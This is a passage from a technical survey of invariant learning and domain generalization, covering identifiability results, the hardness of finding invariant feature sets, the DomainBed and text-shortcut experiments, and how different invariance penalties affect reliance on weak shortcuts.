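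Their evidence that such confounding is common is weaker. On tabular benchmarks, average accuracy in new environments was 77.0% for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, and 73.3% for an ordinary neural network, compared with 64.9% for IRM and 63.1% for V-REx. But each figure is an average over five random settings, which lowers the scores of methods that need careful tuning.

Reddy and colleagues also measured how much information the environment gives about the inputs and the label, and found every kind of shift in every dataset. However, the figures are inconsistent. For hospital readmission, the information about the label (0.068) plus that about the inputs given the label (0.107) should equal the information about the inputs (0.097) plus that about the label given the inputs (2.032). The last figure would have to be about 0.08 for the totals to match. Shifts of every kind could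 also have causes other than a hidden variable.

Under hidden confounding, features can carry more information about the label in the pooled data than within environments, contrary to what one of their theorems implies. For example, if $U$ is 10 in one environment and $-10$ in the other, $X$ and $Y$ are both $U$ plus separate noise, and $X$ also has a tiny effect on $Y$, then $X$ predicts the sign of $Y$ almost perfectly in the pooled data but carries almost no information about $Y$ within an environment.

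Measuring such shifts can be a problem. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that a change in the label's distribution given the input is ill-defined when the environments have different supports, because an input that never occurs in an environment has no label distribution there. An earlier method for predicting in new environments despite hidden confounders could not always identify the right predictor. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025) extended that method in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* by adding prior distributions and estimates of uncertainty.

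Other work combines invariance penalties with extra weight on rare examples. In *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) noted that an environment's average gradient can be small even when the gradients of individual examples point in different directions. Their method gives difficult examples more weight within each environment and computes the invariance penalty on the weighted data. In the hardest of three simulations, the spurious feature agreed with the label 99.9% and 90% of the time in training and 20% and 0.1% at test, while the noise in the features grew about tenfold or more. Worst-group accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 60.5% when the weights affected only the loss. In the easiest simulation, the gap was 3.2 points. These accuracy results are averages of three runs.

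When labels are noisy, weighting by difficulty is risky because many of the hardest examples are mislabelled. The method includes a term that keeps the weights from concentrating on a few examples. With corrupted training data, it gave corrupted examples less extra weight than simpler rules did.

Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, dropped the requirement that the label's dependence on its causes be stable. They look instead for a feature that the label causes in the same way everywhere, and use unlabelled data from the test environment. Let $Z$ be such a feature, with mean $g_+(x)$ when the label is $+1$ and $g_-(x)$ when it is $-1$, given another input $x$. In the test environment,

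$$P(Y=+1\mid x)=\frac{\mathbb E[Z\mid x]-g_-(x)}{g_+(x)-g_-(x)}.$$

The method estimates $g_+$ and $g_-$ from the training environments and $\mathbb E[Z\mid x]$ from the unlabelled test data. In the example with flipped labels, suppose $Z$ averages 1 for label $+1$ and 0 for label $-1$. If $Z$ averages 0.9 among test images with digit bit $+1$, then 90% of them have label $+1$, so 10% of their labels are flipped. The method recovers the test environment's flip rate without test labels, which no penalty on the training environments can do.

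A hidden cause of the label is not a problem here as long as it does not also affect $Z$. In simulations and on data from a physical light tunnel with controlled interventions, the method consistently did better than standard and invariance-based baselines. But it searches over sets of observed variables, and the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of variables. With $L$ classes, it also needs $L-1$ stable effects of the label, so ten classes require nine. When there are fewer, Goddard and Xiang assume that the label probabilities follow a logistic model, which they describe as a heuristic.

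## When can invariant features be identified at all?

A better penalty would fix some of the failures above, but others would remain under any objective because the training distributions lack the information a learner needs. A feature or predictor is *identifiable* if unlimited data from the training environments would single it out. Invariant features are hard to identify because they are defined over every environment, including ones nobody has sampled. Kamath and colleagues pointed out that identifying them is trivially impossible if the possible environments can include an unrelated one, such as a version of Colored-MNIST where the digit disagrees with the label 90% of the time. A regularity that held throughout training fails there, and the training data look the same whether or not that environment exists, so no method can guard against it. Any positive result must first restrict which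 environments are possible.

### Environments that follow a formula

Kamath and colleagues gave each environment a parameter $\theta$ and assumed that $\theta$ determines the distribution of inputs and labels. If the inputs are photographs, for example, $\theta$ could be the date someone took them. Kamath and colleagues asked when a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant for every $\theta$.

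A continuous map is not enough. Their counterexample uses the two-bit model, where $\alpha$ is the digit's error rate and $\beta$ the colour's:

$$(\alpha,\beta)=\begin{cases}(0.1,\ 1.2\,\theta)&\text{if } 0<\theta\le\tfrac14,\\(1.2\,\theta-0.2,\ 0.3)&\text{if }\tfrac14<\theta<1.\end{cases}$$

The learner trains on all of the uncountably many environments with $\theta$ below ¼. The digit is wrong 10% of the time in each, while the colour's error rate varies, so exact IRM selects the predictor $0.8\,X_1$, with a loss of 0.18. Above ¼, the colour's error rate stops changing and the digit's starts to rise. As $\theta$ approaches 1, the digit is almost always wrong and the predictor's loss approaches 1.62. Only the predictor that always outputs zero is invariant across the whole family.

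Smoothing the corner does not help. Suppose the colour's error rate is $\theta$ in every environment, while the digit's is 0.1 for $\theta \le \tfrac14$ and $0.1+e^{-1/(\theta-1/4)}$ for $\theta > \tfrac14$. The digit's error rate is then infinitely differentiable in $\theta$, but the change still cannot be detected from the training environments.

Kamath and colleagues proved a positive result by assuming that the map is *analytic*, meaning that near every point a convergent power series gives each probability as a function of $\theta$. Polynomials, exponentials and sines are analytic. The values of an analytic function on any interval, however short, determine it everywhere, so it cannot be constant on one interval and vary elsewhere. The proof uses the related fact that, on a connected open region, an analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, and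 a random draw lands in such a set with probability zero.

When inputs and labels take finitely many values, almost any two environments are then enough for exact IRM. A representation sorts the inputs into groups, and it is invariant if the expected label within each group does not depend on $\theta$. For a group $S$, let $d_S(\theta)$ be the group's probability and $n_S(\theta)$ the sum of the labels in it, weighted by probability. The expected label is $n_S/d_S$. If this ratio varies with $\theta$, two environments can agree on it only when

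$$n_S(\theta_1)\,d_S(\theta_2)=n_S(\theta_2)\,d_S(\theta_1),$$

and the pairs $(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ that satisfy this equation have measure zero. Finitely many inputs form finitely many groups, so the exceptions for all groups together still have measure zero. Two environments drawn at random therefore expose every group that is not invariant.

The argument does not carry over to scalar IRM, whose constraint depends on the numbers a predictor outputs as well as on how it groups the inputs. This leaves uncountably many candidates, and their exceptions can together form a large set. Kamath and colleagues proved the scalar version only for training sets of positive measure, such as an interval of $\theta$. If the derivative in the constraint is zero throughout an interval, it is zero everywhere.

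Two environments are too few for scalar IRM. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can each take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an analytic family with two parameters. The family includes the environment $\alpha=\beta=\tfrac12$, where the input is independent of the label, so only the zero predictor satisfies the scalar constraint in every environment. But within one environment, the odd predictors that satisfy the constraint form an ellipse through the zero predictor. As with the ellipsoids in the linear model, two of these ellipses almost always meet at a second point, so almost any two environments admit a nonzero predictor that satisfies the constraint in both but violates it in another environment.

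Analyticity is a very strong assumption. It rules out any threshold, change of policy or new camera model between the training environments and later ones. Data cannot confirm it, because analytic and non-analytic families can be practically indistinguishable in training. Even where it holds, it may be of little use. For example, let $\beta=\theta$ and $\alpha=0.1+0.9\,\theta^{10}$. This family is analytic, so two exactly known distributions would be enough to show that the digit is not invariant. The digit is almost always wrong near $\theta=1$, but for $\theta$ below ¼ its error rate exceeds 0.1 by less than one in a million, and estimating the rate that precisely takes about 120 billion images.

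### Inputs outside the training range

A new environment may also contain inputs that never occurred in training. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) studied this for regression in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*. In their model, the label is $Y=f(X)$ plus noise, where the noise may share a hidden cause with $X$. They asked whether the training distribution determines a predictor whose worst-case risk is close to the best achievable.

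Suppose $f$ can be any continuous function and the test inputs cover some region outside the training range. Then, even if the training data determine $f$ exactly at every training input, no predictor is guaranteed a worst-case risk close to the best possible. For every predictor and every number $c$, some model generates exactly the same training data and gives that predictor a worst-case risk at least $c$ above the best. One can construct this model by keeping $f$ unchanged inside the training range and bending it as far as necessary outside. Ahuja and colleagues use the same freedom to prove their impossibility theorem for classification, by tilting a boundary inside a gap in the data.

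We can identify $f$ outside the training range if we assume that its values inside the range determine its values outside. This holds for polynomials of a given degree, and for functions that continue in a straight line from the edge of the data, as the method of Christiansen and colleagues assumes. A weaker assumption is that $f$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. Suppose every test input lies within $\delta$ of the training range. Two candidate functions that agree at the nearest training input can each change by at most $K\delta$ between there and the test input, so their squared difference is at most $4K^2\delta^2$. If the test environments also remove the dependence between $X$ and the hidden cause, this bounds the excess risk. For $K=2$, the bound is 0.16 when $\delta=0.1$ and 16 when $\delta=1$.

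Knowing $f$ everywhere is still not enough if the environments can change $X$ arbitrarily. Take $X=A+\varepsilon_X+\varepsilon_H$ and $Y=\beta X+\varepsilon_Y+\varepsilon_H$, where $\beta$ is now a regression slope. The observed variable $A$ affects $Y$ only through $X$, which lets the learner work out $\beta$. The hidden variable is $H=\sigma\varepsilon_H$, and its scale $\sigma$ has no effect on the training data. Now let a new environment set $X$ equal to $H$. The predictor $bX$ then has error

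$$\varepsilon_Y+\varepsilon_H\,\big(1+\sigma(\beta-b)\big).$$

Any fixed slope other than $\beta$ does arbitrarily badly as $\sigma$ grows. But $\beta$ is not the best slope either, since $b=\beta+1/\sigma$ would remove the hidden noise completely. The best slope depends on $\sigma$, which cannot be determined from the training data.

### When the variables are already given

If the learner starts from a list of recorded variables, the invariant sets can be described exactly. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* assumes that no environment changes how the label arises from its direct causes. Under two conditions on the environments, the invariant sets are those that contain all of the label's direct causes and none of its effects, direct or indirect. There are usually many such sets, but the choice among them doesn't affect prediction, because the other variables add nothing once the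 direct causes are known.

One condition is that adding an effect of the label to the invariant features must break the invariance in at least one environment. Otherwise, an effect whose mechanism never varies would pass as an invariant feature. Zhou and colleagues proved that, in a linear model, no amount of data identifies the invariant features if the label influences the spurious features in the same way in every environment.

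The other condition is that leaving out a direct cause must also break the invariance. This condition can fail when the label's response saturates, because a shift in one cause may push the response onto a plateau where changes in the other causes no longer show. In the paper's simulations, the overlap between the selected and the true causes fell from 0.41 to 0.03 when this condition failed, mostly because the method selected almost nothing. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) also has to exclude exact compensation, where spurious predictors make up for an omitted invariant one.

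Gu and colleagues give a small example in which the environments leave two answers. A variable $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$Y=X_1+\varepsilon_0,\qquad X_2=s\,Y+\varepsilon_2.$$

Here $X_1$ and $\varepsilon_0$ have variance ½, $\varepsilon_2$ has variance 1, and $s$ is ½ in one environment and 2 in the other. The best prediction from $X_2$ alone is $\frac{s}{s^2+1}X_2$, which is $0.4\,X_2$ in both environments, so $X_2$ meets IRM's invariance criterion, as $X_1$ does. IRM would choose between them by average training loss, but both have an average mean squared error of 0.5. If $s$ becomes $-2$, the error of $0.4\,X_2$ rises to 3.4, while that of $X_1$ stays at 0.5.

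The tie occurs only because one value of $s$ happens to be the reciprocal of the other, so a third environment with a different strength would break it. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) simulated similar cases with two features and 200 examples per environment. With two environments, its probability distribution over feature sets had two peaks. With a third, only one set remained invariant. This kind of ambiguity can at least be detected from the data.

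### Recovering hidden variables

*Causal representation learning* tries to recover the hidden variables behind data such as images, and the graph of which ones cause which. In the usual setup, the observed input is $X=g(V)$, where $V$ contains the hidden variables and $g$ is an unknown mixing function that is the same in every environment.

A single dataset is not enough to identify the causal variables. Suppose $V_1=U_1$ and $V_2=V_1+U_2$, where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are independent noise. The pair $(U_1,U_2)$, which has no causal link, explains the data equally well with a different mixing function (the map from hidden variables to observations). In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) explain that changing only the noise $U_2$ between environments would not rule out this alternative. They therefore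 assume *perfect interventions*, which cut a variable off from its causes. For example, if a photographer puts every animal in front of a randomly chosen screen, the background no longer depends on the animal.

Identifying two hidden variables requires one environment without an intervention and, for each variable, one environment with a perfect intervention on it. It also requires a condition that excludes finely tuned coincidences. With more variables, two different perfect interventions on each are enough, which means 20 environments for ten variables. The learner must also know how many hidden variables there are.

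Photographs from two countries rarely differ in this way. Cows stand on grass in both, but more often in one. Such a change is a *soft* intervention and may affect several hidden variables at once. Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, allowed such changes and still recovered the whole graph for linear causal models, but recovered the variables only up to an ambiguity they showed to be basically unavoidable. *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions* (2024) drops linearity but recovers the graph without its edge directions. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, recovered the directions as well by assuming that each hidden variable is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise.

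All four results assume that the mixing function is invertible. No method can determine the order or scaling of the recovered variables, so the table leaves them out.

| Result | How hidden variables influence each other | Mixing function | Changes between environments | What one recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any | Any smooth | Perfect, one variable at a time | Graph and each variable |
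| Jin and Syrgkanis | Linear | Linear | Soft, several at once | Graph; each variable mixed with some of its causes |
| *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions* | Any | Any smooth | Soft, several at once | Graph without directions; each variable mixed with some neighbours |
| Ng and colleagues | Additive Gaussian noise | Any smooth | Soft, several at once | Graph; each variable mixed with some of its causes |

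A recovered variable can be mixed with any direct cause that also directly causes all of the variable's effects. If the variable has no effects, it can be mixed with any of its direct causes. This limits invariant prediction. Suppose location influences which animal appears, and the animal influences no other hidden variable. The recovered "animal" variable may then be partly location, and a predictor that uses only this variable would still depend on location.

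Soft changes also require more environments. For two hidden variables, one of which causes the other, Ng and colleagues' conditions require at least eight environments. For ten variables in a chain, one of their two conditions alone requires 30.

Tests of these methods have been discouraging. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested several on a controlled optical experiment with known causal factors. None recovered the factors consistently, and most failed even on a simpler synthetic version of the data. Common assumptions about the mixing function did not hold in the real system. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of realistic simulations, deliberately tests methods on data that may violate their assumptions. For every method, the average correlation between recovered and true variables was below 0.6, where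 1 would be perfect. These scores may be unreliable, since *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) finds that every metric used for this purpose fails in at least one common evaluation setting.

### Finding the answer can be intractable

Identifiability means that the data determine a unique answer, but computing that answer may still be infeasible. As mentioned earlier, Gu and colleagues proved that finding invariant sets of variables is NP-hard. Their proof translates logic puzzles into regression problems.

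The puzzle, 3SAT, is a list of $k$ clauses, each with three conditions on true-or-false variables. A clause is satisfied if at least one of its conditions holds, and the question is whether some assignment of the variables satisfies every clause. A clause's three conditions can be true or false in eight combinations, seven of which satisfy it. Gu and colleagues create one input for each of these seven combinations in every clause, plus one for the whole puzzle, which makes $7k+1$ inputs.

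In the first environment, the inputs are uncorrelated and each has covariance 1 with the label, so least squares gives weight 1 to every input in any chosen set. The covariances in the second environment keep these weights correct only if the set contains the extra input, exactly $k$ others, and no two that contradict each other. Two ways of satisfying the same clause count as a contradiction, so the set must contain one way per clause, and together these describe a consistent assignment. An invariant set therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Checking a proposed set takes only two regressions, but finding an invariant set is as hard as solving the puzzle.

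Approximating an invariant solution is also hard. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee predictions within $1/(20d)$ of an invariant solution, where $d$ is the number of inputs and the distance is the squared difference relative to the size of the label. A refined construction raises this bound to $d^{-\epsilon}$ for any fixed $\epsilon>0$. Sparse regression is easier in this respect, because efficient methods still predict reasonably well even when selecting the exact variables is intractable.

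Extra structure makes the problem tractable. If the invariant variables are uncorrelated with one another in every environment, one can regress the label on each variable separately and discard those whose weight changes across environments. Gu and colleagues built an estimator on this idea that lets the user choose how much computation to use. A small amount is enough when the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure, and the largest amount requires no more assumptions than exhaustive search. In the simulations of Zhou and colleagues, with 20 features of which four were invariant, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. That search covers only the 4,845 sets of four features, whereas 100 features have about $10^{30}$ subsets of all sizes.

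### What the data can confirm

Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring how much the training environments differ by computing each feature's correlation with the label in every environment, taking the range across environments, and then taking the median of these ranges over features. On the features of ERM networks trained on Colored-MNIST, this median was 0.12 in a setting designed to have no diversity and 0.45 in a highly diverse one. IRM's worst-group accuracy was 61% in the first setting and 84% in the second. A low value is a good reason to collect different environments rather than more examples. A high value does not guarantee that the environments are diverse enough, because a combination of features may be equally predictive in every environment even when each feature's correlation with the label varies. In the earlier linear example with spurious means $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$, each spurious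 feature's correlation with the label moves between 0.71 and 0.95, yet their sum is equally predictive in both environments.

One can also test whether a given set of variables is invariant across the training environments, though not very reliably. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* compared five such tests on sets known to be invariant, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. Two natural designs raised false alarms in about 49% and 100% of the linear cases. The chosen design's rate stayed between 6% and 9%, but it detected an added effect of the label only 28% of the time. Testing is difficult partly because the large differences between environments that identification needs also leave fewer comparable inputs. One can check overlap between training environments, but checking overlap with a future environment requires unlabelled inputs from it.

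Other assumptions are out of reach of the training data:

- that effects do not cancel exactly, which *What Environment Invariance Identifies* lists as uncheckable
- that the function continues in a given way outside the training range
- that future environments belong to the assumed family

Christiansen and colleagues proved that a predictor tuned to one set of possible changes can do worse than the causal function if the real changes go beyond that set.

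The data can only partly test whether the label's own mechanism is stable. If no set of features passes the invariance test, at least one assumption is wrong, but a single passing set does not show that the assumptions are right. In the earlier example of unequal label noise, the digit's error rate differed between the training environments and the colour's did not, so only colour passes. In the two-bit model, swapping the names "digit" and "colour" turns these data into an ordinary problem in which the digit is the right answer. Any reason to prefer the digit here therefore has to come from outside the data.

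## Do the theoretical failures occur in deep networks as they are trained?

Most of the failures above come from models simple enough to solve by hand, and there are two ways to interpret these results. On one reading, they are enough to conclude that invariance objectives will also fail in deep networks, because a linear model with unlimited data and a perfect optimizer is the easiest case such an objective will face. On this view, anyone who expects an objective that fails there to work in a deep network has to explain what the network adds.

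The proofs may not describe what happens in trained deep networks. Most show that a bad predictor exists or has the lowest objective value, not that training finds it. The theoretical models also leave out pretraining, the features a network has already learned, and gradient descent's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others.

The evidence varies by failure. Deep networks do memorize their training data, and the invariance penalty vanishes when they do. Networks trained on the failing version of Colored-MNIST perform badly, but the failure is less clear than the two-bit model predicts. The predictor that Rosenfeld and colleagues built from balls in a high-dimensional space seems to be only a theoretical construction so far.

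### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite for comparing methods under equal conditions. It included nine methods, three rules for choosing hyperparameters, and seven image datasets: Colored-MNIST, rotated digits, and five sets of more natural images, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one environment at a time, trained on the others with 20 random hyperparameter settings per method, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. For the natural images, they fine-tuned ResNet-50, a large image network, with strong data augmentation.

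| Data used to choose hyperparameters | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | ERM, Colored-MNIST | IRM, Colored-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| One training environment at a time | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Examples from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

(The Colored-MNIST figures average over all three environments, each serving once as the test environment. ERM therefore scores higher here than the 17% it gets when colour reverses.)

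No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. IRM's small lead in the last row comes entirely from Colored-MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 1.8 points below ERM, and about half of that gap comes from DomainNet, where IRM scored 36.0% and ERM scored 41.6%.

These results provide little evidence for the theory, although they appear to confirm it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that in every dataset except Colored-MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably not the correct label for a given image. If so, exact IRM and ERM have the same solution in the limit of unlimited data, and we should expect a tie even if IRM works as intended. The deficit on DomainNet must have another cause, such as the penalty interfering with training.

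*ERM++* (2023) later reported that better-tuned ERM beat all recent methods on DomainBed. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the task does not mention pretrained weights, so it is unclear how much of a score to credit to pretraining. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports a method that beat ERM on all the natural-image datasets, but the paper chose hyperparameters using data from the test distribution, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider a valid way to benchmark.

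### Benchmarks without the relevant shift

A benchmark can test an invariance method only if relying on a spurious feature hurts accuracy in the test environment. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argued that most popular benchmarks fail this requirement. Their evidence is a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which models that are more accurate on the training distribution are also more accurate on the test distribution. They proved that this pattern should disappear when a shift exposes reliance on spurious features. It does disappear in Colored-MNIST, where ERM is more accurate than IRMv1 in training but far less accurate at test. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed the pattern. To build better benchmarks, they recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

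Even a benchmark that shows the pattern can contain harmful cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets and found subsets, occasionally comprising more than half of the test set, in which higher training-distribution accuracy went with lower test accuracy. Such a search is likely to turn up a few subsets by chance, but chance would not explain why theirs were also semantically coherent.

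A theorem in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) suggests why ERM does so well on benchmarks of this kind. If a single environment contains every combination of invariant and spurious values, a predictor that is optimal there is optimal in every environment. The theorem assumes that the best prediction for each input is the same in every environment. Colored-MNIST violates this assumption because the expected label for a red image of a given digit differs between environments.

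*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) argues that the best prediction often changes between environments in language tasks. It proves that pooled ERM is then suboptimal and that ERM given information about the environment can do strictly better. Reddy and colleagues proposed the same remedy for hidden confounding.

A recent text benchmark, *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), does include a harmful shift, in which the link between a text's source and its label changes after training. For example, one hospital's notes may mention drug abuse unusually often because of how they were sampled. A classifier that recognizes the hospital's typical abbreviations will overestimate drug abuse once the sampling changes. The toolkit sets the strength of the link separately for training and test data and includes nineteen methods, including IRM. ERM failed under these shifts,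 and so did choosing models by test-environment performance. Resampling the training data to remove the link remained a strong baseline.

This benchmark is also an imperfect test of IRM. If the label influences the text, the sources differ by label shift, under which IRM rejects useful features. Tan and colleagues derived the condition that the prediction should be independent of the source among examples with the same label, which is closer to C-MMD than to IRM.

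Zhou and colleagues, who also measured the diversity of environments in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, suggest as a rule of thumb that low-dimensional shortcuts that shift strongly, as in Colored-MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, favour methods that compare statistics between environments or groups, while the subtle, high-dimensional shifts in DomainBed do not. But even on their version of Colored-MNIST, IRM's advantage over ERM was small. With 500 training images, IRM scored 72% and ERM 69%, and with 2,000, IRM scored 91% and ERM 90%. A network that saw only grey images scored 82% and 93%, respectively.

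### Does ordinary training already learn the features?

If a network trained without a penalty already contains the invariant features, the penalty only has to select among them. The earlier results on Waterbirds support this idea, since refitting only the final layer of ERM networks raised worst-group accuracy considerably.

The text experiments in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* provide similar evidence about IRM itself. They trained a single linear layer, with either ERM or IRMv1, on the 768 output features of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model whose weights were frozen. The tasks were to classify book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. Each task had a shortcut, produced in one of three ways: the label determined an inserted word, a hidden variable influenced both the word and the label, or examples were selected so that a feature of the text agreed with the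 label. For the first and third kinds, the shortcut agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, and never at test.

IRM had higher test accuracy than ERM in all nine combinations of task and shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On book reviews with an inserted word, ERM's accuracy was 11.7% and IRM's was 67.2%. On data like the training data, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ERM.

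The frozen features therefore contained enough information about the task, and ERM failed because of the weights in the last layer. However, the shortcuts were mostly artificial, and the experiments do not show whether a network trained from scratch, or fine-tuned on data with a strong shortcut, would keep the features it needs. The earlier experiment with pruning after training suggests that a network can lose them.

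The linear theory is also directly relevant because the features were fixed. A linear layer on 768 features is the kind of model that Rosenfeld and colleagues analyzed, apart from their Gaussian assumption. In their theorem, two environments are enough when there is one spurious direction, and each text experiment had one designed shortcut. The success is therefore consistent with the theorem, which predicts trouble when many shortcuts vary at once. Memorization was not a risk either, because the three tasks had 70,000 to 101,460 training examples and few weights to fit.

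Another test used a naturally occurring shortcut, gender, in telling two professions apart from short biographies. The environments were resampled so that gender matched the profession's typical gender 99% and 80% of the time. After the correlation reversed, average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM. The gain was larger for similar professions, such as physician and nurse, whose biographies contain fewer other clues.

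The choice of environments matters. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* describes earlier work on natural language inference in which IRM helped little when the environments were ordinary text genres. IRM did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

### What each penalty does to a weak shortcut

In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang and colleagues studied penalties when a model relies only slightly on a shortcut, which is the state a successful penalty should produce. They used a method from Landau theory in physics, which describes how a magnet loses its magnetization at a critical temperature. The penalty strength corresponds to the temperature.

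Their simplest model predicts $w\theta x$ from one feature $x$. The weight $w$ stands for the representation, $\theta$ for the classifier, and the product $\beta=w\theta$ is the reliance on the feature. With squared loss and weight decay of strength $\mu$, the objective without a penalty is, up to a constant,

$$-a\,w\theta+\tfrac{m}{2}(w\theta)^2+\tfrac{\mu}{2}(w^2+\theta^2),\qquad a=\mathbb E[XY],\quad m=\mathbb E[X^2].$$

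When both weights are tiny, the first and last terms dominate because they are quadratic in the weights, while the middle term is quartic. The model learns the feature only if $|a|>\mu$, since otherwise weight decay adds more to the loss than learning the feature removes.

A penalty can enter at either order. Matching feature averages between environments penalizes a multiple of $w^2$. This competes directly with the gain from the feature, so a strong enough penalty keeps the weight at zero. Matching covariances penalizes a multiple of $w^4$, and the leading term for V-REx and IRMv1 is a multiple of $(w\theta)^2$. These are negligible next to the gain when the weights are tiny, so they cannot stop the feature from starting to grow and can only limit how far it grows. If $\gamma$ measures how much the feature varies between environments, and $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_4$ are the strengths of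 a quadratic and a quartic penalty, the final reliance is

$$|\beta|=\frac{\max\big(0,\ |a|-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)}\big)}{m+\lambda_4\gamma}.$$

The quadratic penalty brings the numerator to zero at $\lambda_2=(a^2/\mu-\mu)/\gamma$, while the quartic penalty only makes the denominator larger. The values below are for $a=0.5$, $m=2.25$, $\gamma=1$ and $\mu=0.2$.

| Penalty strength | Reliance, quadratic penalty | Reliance, quartic penalty |
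|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.109 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.003 |

A stable feature has a smaller $\gamma$ and therefore a higher threshold. Any quadratic penalty between the two thresholds removes the shortcut and keeps the stable feature.

Wang and colleagues checked the predicted thresholds in trained models with one feature, and the measurements agreed closely with the predictions. They started with 52 settings but dropped 24 that had too few usable points for a fit.

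They then trained models on a stable feature, a shortcut and four noise features in four environments, and reversed the shortcut at test time. With 256 examples per environment, the penalties damaged the stable feature at lower strengths than with 8,192. The stable feature has the same true average in every environment, but the measured averages differ by chance, and a penalty on averages also penalizes these chance differences. For the method that matches averages, the measured $\gamma$ of the stable feature was 0.0286 with 256 examples and 0.0005 with 8,192. By the threshold formula, the method should eliminate the stable feature at a penalty strength of about 56 in the smaller sample and about 3,000 in the larger one. The shortcut disappears at about 0.6 in both, so more data widens the range of penalty strengths that remove the shortcut but keep the stable feature.

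ReLU networks with one, two and three hidden layers of 32 units showed the same broad patterns on the larger sample. But the penalty strengths at which these patterns appeared, and the behavior at very strong penalties, varied with the network, so a practitioner cannot use the theory to choose $\lambda$.

The design of these experiments favours the quadratic methods, because the stable feature has the same distribution in every environment, a condition that methods matching feature distributions require.

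A combination of features can also carry useful information. In another test, two features each shifted between environments, but the shifts cancelled in their sum, which predicted the label reliably. Penalties that treated each feature separately destroyed the sum. A version built with prior knowledge of how the features varied together preserved it, but none of the ordinary methods consistently preserved it while removing the shortcut.

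### Digits with a corner marker

The test closest to a practical network used a network with two hidden layers of 390 units and MNIST digits with 25% of the labels flipped. The shortcut was a bright patch in the corner. Its correlation with the label averaged 0.70 in training, varying only slightly among the four training environments, and was $-0.70$ at test.

Wang and colleagues built two versions. In the first, all environments contained the same digit images with the same flipped labels, and only the markers differed. In the second, the environments contained different images, matched for digit and label counts. Accuracy in the table is measured by AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Because of the flipped labels, a model that identified every digit correctly would have a test AUC of 0.75. Marker response is the change in the output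 when the marker appears, relative to ERM.

| Images | Method and penalty strength | Marker response | AUC on true digit class | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | ERM | 1 | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| Same | MMD on averages, $10^6$ | 0.010 | 0.981 | 0.734 |
| Same | V-REx, $3\cdot10^4$ | 0.006 | 0.974 | 0.735 |
| Same | Fishr, $3\cdot10^7$ | 0.008 | 0.978 | 0.735 |
| Different | ERM | 1 | 0.977 | 0.217 |
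| Different | V-REx, $10^3$ | 0.088 | 0.961 | 0.545 |
| Different | Fishr, $10^6$ | 0.150 | 0.967 | 0.552 |
| Different | Fishr, $10^7$ | 0.013 | 0.914 | 0.543 |

When every environment used the same images, several penalties came close to the best possible result. When the images differed between environments, V-REx and Fishr removed most of the marker's influence, but their test AUC was only a little above chance. Fishr also lost information about the digit at the higher penalty strength. IRM damaged the digit features early in training, even in the easier setting with the same images.

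Real environments resemble the harder version, since photos from the two countries would show different individual animals. But the harder version also had 10,840 images per environment instead of 43,370, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the smaller sample and how much from the differences between images.

### Conflict between the penalty and the training loss

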